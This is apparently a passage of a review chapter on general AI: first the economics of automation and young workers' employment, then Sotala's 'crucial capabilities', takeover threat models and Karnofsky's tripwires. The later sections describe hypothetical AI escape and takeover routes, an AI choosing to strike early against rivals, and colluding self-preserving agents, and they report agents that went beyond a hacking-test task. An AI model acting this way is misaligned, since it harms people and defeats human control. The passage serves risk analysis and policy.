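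Most people still have work after two centuries of mechanisation, which cheaper production alone doesn't explain. In the model, jobs also come from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as testing software or taking X-rays, which nobody did in 1850. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement cut the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, displacement cut demand by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. They inferred these figures from shifts in labour's share of income within industries, so the figures' accuracy depends on the model's. In the model, new tasks may also arrive too late to replace lost work, or not arrive at all.

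*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear in the data before new jobs do. It separates employment at firms that existed in 1978 from employment at firms that entered later. If that pattern holds for AI, early statistics will make the technology look worse for workers than it turns out to be. However, early losses look the same whether or not new jobs follow, so it would be rash to assume that they will.

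Forecasts of job loss differ widely, partly because forecasters count different things. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations and put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn assessed individual workers' tasks, which vary a lot within an occupation, and arrived at 9 percent. Both figures estimate what machines might be technically able to do, not how many workers will be laid off. More recent forecasts come from people whose companies sell AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, cite a warning by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

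### Acemoglu's estimate of 2024

Acemoglu applied the task model to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He wanted to know how much AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. A result called Hulten's theorem makes the calculation short. For small changes, the gain is the share of the economy that the technology affects, multiplied by the average saving in cost:

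0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The first number is the share of work, by value, that AI could affect. It is based on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models could speed up. The second is the share of those tasks that firms would find worth automating within the decade, which Acemoglu took from a study of computer vision. The third is the saving in the total cost of the affected tasks, which is 14.4 percent. In two experiments, one with customer-support agents and one with professional writers, AI saved an average of about 27 percent of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks.

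Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over a decade, or about 0.07 percent a year. He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 percent because, he argued, the experiments behind it had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Every input was reasonable in early 2024 but is now dated. The 23 percent figure is the most open to question, because it describes vision systems that a firm must pay to adapt to each use, while a general-purpose model can do many tasks from the start. Yet even if that figure were 100 percent, meaning that firms found it worthwhile to automate every exposed task, the gain would be only 2.9 percent over ten years. For a large effect, AI would have to reach more tasks and save more on each. The same framework can produce higher estimates. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied it to other readings of the evidence and got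 between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's annual figure.

Later measurements suggest that Acemoglu's inputs were too low. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a rise in AI scores on a software-engineering benchmark from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. They also cite a test of economically valuable tasks in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time, and surveys in which close to half of American workers report using AI. However, success on a benchmark does not necessarily save a firm money. Hulten's theorem is also a poor guide when the change is large, so his calculation could not forecast a world where machines do nearly everything, whatever inputs it used.

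### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who used records from ADP, an American payroll company, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people each month. The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or speed up, and compared employment by age.

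The study found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

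The declines came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures fell in exposed and unexposed jobs alike. They are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help them work. The task model would predict this pattern, which is the best reason for taking AI seriously as a cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report reasons for doubt. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The figures come from a set of firms the researchers could follow from 2018 and are adjusted for other features of those occupations.

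| Adjustment | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | −18% |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9% |
| All of these together | −8%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate, which is hard to interpret. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, and the unadjusted estimate would then wrongly attribute some of that to AI. Or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

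The gap is also much smaller outside ADP's data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percent in ADP's payroll records, which lean towards large firms and exposed occupations. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was also changing before ChatGPT existed. It rose sharply relative to other jobs during the pandemic, then fell about 30 percentage points from its peak, and about 13 of those points reversed the pandemic rise.

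Fairlie and Wu looked for the same trouble in unemployment. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and studied people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree but no higher one and are no longer studying. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because the rate always jumps in June, when new graduates enter the job market. The 2026 rate was 7.3 percent, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within the range of 6.3 percent in 2022 to 7.8 percent in 2024. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking adds almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant rise in 2026. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

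Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and becomes a hotel receptionist lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 1.9 percent. The unemployment rate doesn't measure the career and the considerable income that such a graduate may still have lost. Fairlie and Wu add that 2026 may be the first year when workplaces used AI widely enough to detect its effects on graduates, so the classes of 2027 and after could fare worse.

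### Was it remote work?

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI. Juniors need supervision and learn by sitting near more experienced colleagues. Remote work makes both harder, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire someone who already knows the job. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, and Lambert and Schindler found a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI. If a study measures only exposure to AI, its estimate may therefore include the effect of remote work.

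Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Taken alone, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict the decline in junior hiring. A rise of two standard deviations in either one, from well below average to well above it, goes with a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often could not be distinguished from zero. They also found that firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

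Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on their payroll records, and AI exposure still predicted a decline after they accounted for remote work. The difference seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and identified juniors by role and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified them by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

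Neither explanation fits the timing well. The junior share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, as the Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, so AI can't have started the decline. But remote work spread in 2020, and the gap in the payroll data was still widening in 2026, so remote work would have to be acting very slowly. Deming suggests that the two causes are linked, because remote work broke junior jobs into separate pieces that pass through a computer, and work in that form is much easier to hand to a machine.

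Evidence from other countries on whether AI is reducing young people's employment is mixed. In Germany, full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 percent between mid-2022 and early 2026, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8 percent, according to ifo Institute figures in ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026). That closely resembles the American payroll result. The EU agency Eurofound, however, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the Union. Its hiring rates, given in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent for young workers between 2022 and 2025 and from 10.2 to 8.9 percent for those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional drop for the older group. Statistics Canada's findings fit the AI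 explanation even less well. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the monthly hiring rate for young Canadians fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs most open to substitution.

Employers' plans give some support to the AI explanation. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardized, and others read that it needed judgement and knowledge of context. Those who read that it needed judgement were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. So the task matters more than the worker's age, as the task model implies. Managers also expected AI to reduce hiring of both junior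 and experienced staff, and of juniors more, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that they would expect it to increase hiring of experienced staff. These answers are intentions, and managers are often wrong about their own hiring.

As of late 2026, AI has not caused mass unemployment in any of these economies. Young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations exposed to AI, at least in the United States and Germany. AI is probably part of the reason, but economists could reasonably attribute anywhere from a small share to most of the difficulty to it.

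### A machine that works for three dollars an hour

All of this evidence concerns partial automation, in which displaced workers can move to tasks that machines can't do. Workers would lose that option if AGI were cheap enough and robots could do the physical work. New tasks, which have helped workers in the past, would no longer help them, because machines could do those tasks as soon as they appeared.

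Suppose a machine can do a job for 3 dollars an hour, including hardware, electricity and supervision. An employer who pays a person 20 dollars an hour for identical work is wasting 17 dollars an hour, and will lose customers to a competitor who uses the machine. A law, a contract or sentiment may hold the wage up for a while, but in an open market nobody can keep earning much more than 3 dollars an hour for that work.

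The argument applies only to work that is the same whether a person or a machine does it. A congregation that wants a human priest, or a crowd that pays to watch people run, is buying something a machine can't supply. The 3-dollar price of machine labour isn't fixed either. It depends on how scarce the machines are and what else they could be doing, so where wages would settle is an open question.

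*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines become able to do all work. It ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines master the simplest first. Automating those tasks crowds people into the ones that remain, which lowers what each worker adds. But investment in machines increases the output of the automated tasks, and because a product needs all of its tasks, this makes the human work more valuable. Wages rise as long as investment keeps up with automation. If it doesn't, people have to compete with machines at tasks both can do, and wages drop to what the machines cost, which can happen before AGI arrives.

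The long-run effect of automation on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there are always enough tasks too complex for the machines of the time, automation is never complete and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with scenarios in which AGI arrives after twenty years and after five. In both, wages grow for a time before they collapse, so a decade of rising pay would not show whether a collapse is coming.

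In this model, automating the last 1 percent of tasks could change wages more than automating the first 99 percent. If machines ran a hospital for almost nothing, but the law required a doctor to spend an hour on each patient's case, doctors' time would limit how many patients the hospital could treat, and doctors could charge accordingly. If that hour were automated too, they would lose their bargaining power.

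Restrepo doubts that people will keep doing such bottleneck work. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he studies an economy where computing power keeps growing and can do all economically valuable work. He divides work into bottlenecks, which growth needs in order to continue, and supplementary work, which it doesn't need. Because a bottleneck holds back everything else, it becomes worthwhile to automate every one, however much computing power that takes. People may keep some supplementary work. Their wages converge on the value of the computing power it would take to replace them.

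For example, suppose a machine needs one unit of computing power to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and that unit could earn 3 dollars elsewhere. The bookkeeper's hour is then worth 3 dollars. If the same unit could later earn 50 dollars designing drugs, the bookkeeper could charge up to 50, because a firm that used a machine for the books would be giving up that much. So wages under AGI could be higher than today's. Labour's share of income still goes to zero in Restrepo's model, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. If machines do 99 times as much work as people, at the same pay for the same work, wages make up 1 percent of total income. If everyone then stopped working, output would barely change.

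Restrepo's result is similar to Korinek and Suh's collapse, though it sounds less alarming. In both, pay under full automation follows the earnings of the machines that could do the same job. They differ over what those machines earn, which depends on how fast people build more of them and how productive they become.

Automation could make people poorer as a group if machines compete with them for scarce resources. Some economists think it can't, because people could always ignore the machines and go on working for one another as they do now. That would be right if people needed only each other's labour, but they also need land, energy and metals, and machines need some of these too. If the owners of data centres can outbid farmers for electricity, people won't be able to return to the old economy. Korinek and Suh include this case, and find that scarce resources that can't be reproduced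 may deepen the fall in wages, because more of the income goes to their owners.

### What full automation would take away

Job loss has so far usually been gradual, visible in statistics and possible to remedy. These features depend to very different degrees on automation being partial.

Automation has displaced workers gradually because firms had to adapt machines to each task, and because displaced workers could try other employers. An AGI would need little adapting, so the pace would depend on whether computing power or algorithms were scarce. If computing power were scarce, firms could replace people only as fast as they built data centres, and wages would have time to adjust. If computing power were plentiful but an algorithm were missing, wages in an occupation could stay high until someone released the algorithm, then fall suddenly. The need for robots might slow the change in physical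 work, which would leave plumbers much safer than accountants until displaced accountants retrained and competed for plumbing jobs.

Measurement would be easier in one respect, because a halving of labour's share of income would be noticeable without records of 243 million new hires. But the American payroll study, Lambert and Schindler's study and the German figures all rely on comparing more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, and if machines can do all jobs, there is no unexposed group left to compare. Wages would also be a weaker warning sign, since in Korinek and Suh's scenarios they can still be rising shortly before they collapse.

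Partial and near-total automation differ most in how workers can be compensated. When automation is partial, laid-off workers can move to other jobs, and governments can pay to help them do so. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that Americans who lost highly exposed jobs from 2025 onwards searched about a month longer than other laid-off workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. The bank had to guess from occupation and industry which layoffs were due to AI. Still, unemployment insurance can cover an extra month of searching, and the higher risk of being out of work a year later calls for retraining or wage support.

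Retraining is useless if machines can do the next job too. Unemployment insurance depends on most people having jobs and paying into the fund. Full automation would require a permanent transfer from the owners of machines, land and energy to everyone else, through taxes, a basic income or shares in the machines. There would probably be enough money, because output in these models is far higher than today's. Paying it out would depend on the consent of owners who no longer needed anyone's labour, and on governments that could no longer raise most of their revenue from wages. A later section covers the political effects.

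Under full automation, workers would therefore still lose earnings, and the means to compensate them would still exist, but they could no longer recover by finding other work. Even a perfectly obedient AGI, sold to willing buyers, could end most paid work, so technological unemployment on the largest scale is a risk of general AI.

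## Can one capability be enough for a catastrophe before superintelligence?

The case for treating general AI as a separate danger has so far rested on the breadth of its abilities. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that a catastrophe may not require much breadth. Bostrom and several others had reasoned that an AGI could become superintelligent, and that a superintelligence could take over the world. But superintelligence matters to this argument only because we assume it includes the abilities needed for a takeover. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous.

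Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities. His examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and he expects there are others. Such an ability could emerge at any stage between narrow AI and full superintelligence, so people who watch only for superintelligence might miss what he calls a "dumb" AGI that is still dangerous. His argument is also a reply to the common objection that we needn't worry about superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. A system only has to beat us on the dimensions that matter for doing harm.

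Some harm requires no superhuman ability. Sotala notes that someone of ordinary human intelligence who controlled a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure analysis from 2026, similarly argues that an AI system of limited ability can have large effects if it is widely used or has a critical job.

### Three abilities that could do great harm

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, describes a biological warfare scenario in which an AI becomes better at attacking with disease than humanity is at defending against it, and has moderate skill in logistics and production. The AI releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. The scenario doesn't require a "hard takeoff", in which an AI quickly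 becomes superhuman at everything. A small edge in one field might be enough, because attack is often easier than defence. Sotala credits this point to the security writer Bruce Schneier, who notes that a defender has to succeed every time, while an attacker has to succeed only once. For example, a government may spend millions on containing a plague that cost little to make, and then face a new variant.

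Turchin and Denkenberger imagine cyberwarfare with a computer virus that contains narrow AI. The virus scans a person's email and writes a message that looks like one from a colleague, with an infected attachment. It adapts to many types of hardware, although it has no general intelligence and can't improve itself. A few infected machines would be enough for a catastrophe if they controlled nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the virus might have to stop power, transport and food production in many countries at once, all of which increasingly depend on computers.

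Social manipulation is the least direct of the three, because the people an AI manipulates have to do the damage. Sotala's summary includes it both as a source of power and as a way for an AI to escape its developers' control. Turchin and Denkenberger think election interference has a small chance of leading to the collapse of civilization through civil wars and global instability.

### Two kinds of strategic advantage

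Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a lower standard, the major strategic advantage, which is sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that released a plague and killed 300 million people before the survivors cut its power would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one.

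Sotala thinks a clever AI might not wait until it was sure of winning, because it may have rivals. Suppose it would have a 60 percent chance of taking over if it prepared for two more years, and a 10 percent chance if it acted today. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that another AI will get there first, waiting gives it only a 6 percent chance (0.6 × 0.1), so it would do better to act today. It would probably fail, but the attempt might still kill millions of people.

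Turchin and Denkenberger give a reason to expect close rivals. In 2018 they estimated that about a hundred teams were working on AGI and that all would succeed within two years of one another, or about one every seven days on average. The number of teams and the two-year span are both guesses, but even with ten teams the average gap would be only about ten weeks.

Sotala worries that even a disaster that fell short of a takeover would weaken institutions and make long-term planning harder, so that the next AI to get out of control would do more damage.

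### Adding up the routes

The argument about power-seeking AI is a chain, and it fails if any necessary step fails. Sotala's argument is disjunctive, which means that it lists several routes to catastrophe and any one of them is enough. His routes include escape, deliberate release and a gradual takeover in which people hand over decisions bit by bit. He suggests asking how good a system would have to be at each crucial capability in order to be dangerous. We can write this as a condition:

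a system is dangerous if aᵢ > tᵢ for at least one ability i

Here aᵢ is the system's level in ability i, and tᵢ is the level at which that ability could cause a catastrophe, given the world's defences. A system has to cross only one threshold to be dangerous in this sense, so it could become dangerous long before it became superintelligent. A superhuman chess program might never cross any threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a similar model, in which risk consists of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In those terms, aᵢ is part of the threat and tᵢ reflects our vulnerability.

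How much the extra routes to catastrophe add to the total risk depends on whether the catastrophes tend to occur together. Suppose each of the three abilities has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in some period. If the three catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. If they always occur together, the chance is 10 percent, and the second and third routes add nothing.

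The truth probably lies between these cases. In a hypothetical example, safeguards have a 20 percent chance of failing across the AI industry. If they fail, each route has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and if they hold, no route leads to catastrophe. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now 17.5 percent (0.2 × 0.875).

Which case applies may depend on the kind of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a self-improving system that would develop weapons, attack infrastructure and manipulate people at once. For such a system, the three routes are one event, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the risk. Narrow tools are more likely to come from different developers and face different defenders, since different people monitor epidemics and patch software. Disjunctive reasoning therefore adds more to the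 estimated risk before superintelligence than after it.

Sotala accepts the criticism that the usual takeover story has many specific details, each of which might be wrong. Listing alternatives helps only if they are reasonably likely. A hundred independent routes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, have a combined chance of only about one in ten thousand. Sotala's summary shows that the takeover story can't be the whole risk, but it gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show how large the rest is.

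### Who or what causes the catastrophe

The most detailed account of these routes is Turchin and Denkenberger's classification, which lists unemployment among the risks of narrow AI. They sorted the risks by the AI's power because power tends to grow with time and so indicates how long we have to prepare. They also sorted them by who or what causes the catastrophe, to show whether to aim prevention at programmers, governments, society as a whole or the AI itself.

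Their scale of power runs from narrow AI through "young AI" to "mature AI". Young AI is at or somewhat above human level and has begun to improve itself, but it is still weak enough that being switched off is a threat to it. Mature AI has taken over the Earth. Among human causes, they distinguish error, terrorism, and gambles by people who accept a small risk of disaster for personal gain. Other columns cover an AI's bugs and aims, the interaction of many agents, and systems with no agency. The table below gives some of their examples, with the columns merged into two.

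| Stage | People cause it | An AI acts, for its own aims or its owners' |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | an accident in critical infrastructure; AI in dangerous biotechnology; swarms of killer drones | ransomware that improves itself |
| Young AI | no examples | an AI stages a disaster to escape; a doomsday weapon for global blackmail |
| Mature AI | no examples | an AI fixated on making paperclips |

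As AI becomes more powerful, the examples move almost entirely from the left column to the right. The ransomware is a partial exception because it would improve itself by paying people to add new features. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that the methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends on people.

They also think narrow AI could provide a decisive strategic advantage. A nuclear superpower's secret service already has armed forces, informants and ample money, and an AI that played geopolitics like a board game might help it use them. Narrow AI could also speed up the development of other military technology. They add that this advantage would be much weaker than a superintelligence's, and that its owner might still have to fight a war.

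They write that a narrow AI virus that affected only one area, such as biotechnology or civilian infrastructure, would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe, though many such viruses at once might. Their disagreement with Sotala is smaller than it seems, because they define a catastrophe much more strictly.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether the AI intends the harm, how competent it is, and whether one agent or several are involved. In its example of sudden loss of control, the AI only needs to be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it intends one. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke focus on military AI. They examine swarms of autonomous weapons and the barriers to using them, and identify six ways AI in or around nuclear weapons systems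 could make escalation more likely.

### Superhuman services without a superhuman agent

Sotala's "dumb" AGI is still an agent with goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which superhuman abilities exist without any such agent. For example, a translation service could learn psychology, chemistry and geophysics to improve its translations until they were better than any human's. It would still only turn one text into another, and making plans about the world would not help it do this.

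Drexler thinks general AI could consist of many services like this, including one that develops new services. He calls this comprehensive AI services. As these services take over AI research tasks, progress could lead to faster progress, as in the theory of self-improving AI, but no single system would have to rewrite itself or want anything.

This makes takeover less worrying and crucial capabilities more worrying, because a dangerous ability could become a product that anyone can rent. Drexler expects that we can manage what AI systems might choose to do and is more concerned about what people will choose to do with them. Services could help someone commit a crime or build a dangerous agent. They could also interact in ways that amount to agency, even though nobody designed them to.

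Drexler includes agents in his model, provided they have stable, bounded tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a bounded task, to pass a hacking test, and still went far outside it. A limited task may therefore be a weaker safeguard than Drexler supposed. But he also expected bounded systems to need careful development and testing, and the test those agents faced was faulty.

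### Tripwires

Crucial capabilities become useful for policy when somebody says in advance which ones matter and what should happen if they appear. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes six tripwires, which are abilities that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong precautions. Each tripwire is the condition in an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must prevent users from getting that help or, failing that, delay the model.

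| Tripwire | What the AI could do | Karnofsky's view of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical or biological weapons | advise a person with a college education but no relevant expertise as well as an expert could | trillions of dollars, by comparison with COVID-19 |
| Advanced chemical or biological weapons | raise moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a top team of 2023 | possibly worse than a natural pandemic |
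| Persuasion | change far more minds or votes per dollar than professionals do now | hard to quantify |
| Broad cyber operations | raise a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the top intelligence services | hard to estimate, and a weaker case |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | find valuable new flaws much faster, or new ways to exploit them | perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, and a weaker case |
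| AI research and development | do the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or greatly speed up progress in some other way | speculative, but possibly extreme |

Karnofsky chose abilities that might appear fairly soon, could do great damage and would need precautions that are hard to put in place. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than 10 billion. These thresholds are far lower than Sotala's, which is ten million deaths. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about 10 billion dollars, near Karnofsky's lower threshold, but came nowhere near killing that many people. So a system could have one of these abilities without having a major strategic advantage.

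Each tripwire comes with an idea for a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. For basic biological weapons, amateurs would use the AI to attempt safe laboratory tasks about as difficult as making a weapon. If they succeeded, the developer should assume that the model might well have the dangerous ability. Most tests at the time were much easier. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but passing one shows very little, because a model that can answer questions about pathogens may not be able to help an amateur grow them.

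Karnofsky calls his list a sketch and says that further analysis might remove any item from it. He based it on conversations with AI companies, government institutes and other experts, and on rough estimates of damage, but he doesn't publish a full analysis of any one threat. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. The next section covers measurements of which of these abilities current systems have.

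### Misuse or takeover?

A critic might reply that a narrow tool does nothing until somebody uses it. If a terrorist designs a virus with a biology program, that is misuse, and no machine has taken control of anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this view by distinguishing autonomy, generality and intelligence (skill at a task) in AI systems. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be highly autonomous and skilled, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it could only drive.

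*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also argues that narrow systems probably lack the general knowledge to escape human control, and it proposes keeping them that way. A general AI that was not an agent could produce a narrow system's training data and leave out fields such as persuasion and hacking. The narrow system might then be superhuman at its job but unable to escape by itself. However, narrow agents with a goal of self-preservation might collude and combine their skills, and a narrow AI might find a way to build a more capable version of itself.

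A catastrophe doesn't require a takeover, though the critic is mostly right about takeover. An epidemic that kills ten million people is a catastrophe whether a terrorist or a machine planned it. A catastrophe doesn't require a malicious user either. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that computer errors have been a main cause of nuclear near misses, and that one man, Stanislav Petrov, prevented a war in 1983 by intervening. An automated system could misread a radar signal and launch missiles without being general or hostile.

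An AI used as a tool can also end up making its users' decisions. Sotala imagines a company whose AI only gives advice. Because the advice has never been wrong, no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it, so the AI is effectively in charge. He also lists reasons people might set an AI free on purpose, including profit, crime, ethical conviction and overconfidence in its safety.

The objection does show that the idea of crucial capabilities contains two separate claims. One is that a misaligned AGI could do catastrophic harm before it became superintelligent. The other is that people could do such harm with a tool that has no aims of its own. Evidence that a biology program helps novices make pathogens supports the second claim but has almost no bearing on the first. The remedies also differ, since a developer can deal with misuse by controlling who gets access, but this won't correct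 a system's own aims.

### How narrow can a dangerous ability be?

Cyberwarfare involves many abilities. An intelligence service that wants to shut down a country's power grid has to choose targets, find flaws in their software, exploit those flaws, avoid detection and coordinate the attack. Social manipulation may be even broader, because persuading people about anything that matters requires some knowledge of what they believe and want. If these abilities depend on general competence, they won't arrive long before AGI.

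Karnofsky sets two cyber tripwires, a broad one covering most of what a top intelligence service can do remotely and a narrow one covering only finding and exploiting flaws, which he thinks may suit language models particularly well. He concedes that the narrow ability alone doesn't clearly pose a major risk, because a damaging attack takes much more than a flaw and a way to exploit it. The danger would come from finding so many valuable flaws that defenders couldn't keep up.

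Sotala's plague scenario has the same complication. The AI needs skill in logistics and production as well as in biology. It also needs a way to keep itself running afterwards, because an AI that destroyed civilization while it still depended on human power stations would destroy itself too. So the formula is too simple if it treats abilities one at a time. It would be more accurate to say that a system is dangerous if it has every ability in some sufficient set, and for a takeover even the smallest such set may be large.

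How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends partly on its aims. Sotala compares an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi with one whose goal is to make living people happy. The first might accept any number of deaths, while the second would have to take control without killing many people, which is much harder. An AI that perceived a threat might also attack before it was able to rebuild afterward.

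A major strategic advantage requires fewer capabilities, because nothing has to keep working after the catastrophe. A single AI system doesn't have to supply all of them either. A terrorist group might have a laboratory and lack only the expertise, which an AI could supply. This is why Karnofsky's first tripwire concerns advice. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a narrow AI could take over early, but fairly weak against the claim that people could use one to cause an early catastrophe.

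### Thresholds that move

The thresholds in the formula depend on the world's defences, which can improve. Karnofsky left fraud off his list for this reason. AI might be very useful to fraudsters, but early cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, including detection by AI, before the damage became too great. He says this is partly true of biological weapons too, because society could restrict access to materials and DNA synthesis. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise argues that we can't judge a model's potential for harm apart from the society that uses it.

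Drexler takes this furthest. He distinguishes Bostrom's "superpower", an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, from a "supercapability", which is merely enormous by present standards. Only one agent can have a given superpower at a time, so if defenders have supercapabilities too, an attacker has no superpower. He suggests using advanced AI services to simulate attacks, design defences against them and deploy those defences with resources to spare before any hostile superintelligence exists. He admits that his outline leaves open how a world of rival governments would reach that position.

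The IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar point about states. It argues that the United States would not automatically gain supremacy by developing superintelligence a week before China, because supremacy depends on the gap between their abilities.

A major strategic advantage depends less on relative ability, though. Only one party can dominate the world, but thousands could each be able to kill ten million people if attack were easier than defence. Giving everyone the same dangerous ability would prevent a decisive advantage, but it might increase the number of parties with a major one.

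Defences also take time. Software companies that can fix 120 serious flaws a week would keep up with an AI system that helps attackers find 100. If a better model helped attackers find 300, the backlog would grow by 180 a week until the companies sped up their repairs. They may well manage this, since the same model can help them, but attackers would have an opening until they did. Turchin and Denkenberger expect antivirus companies to cope with AI viruses that improve gradually, but fear a sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise. The capability needed for a catastrophe can also fall over time, because as industry automates, attackers have more machines to hijack and an AI depends less on people to keep its power on.

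For this reason, automated AI research may be the most important of Karnofsky's tripwires, although it harms nobody directly. He estimates that the leading research teams have at most a few hundred people each. An AI that could replace them might be like hiring hundreds of thousands more. It could quickly produce systems that cross the other thresholds while defenders were still preparing for the previous generation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore treats strong autonomous research ability as a natural deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready.

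## Which dangerous capabilities have arrived, and in what kind of system?

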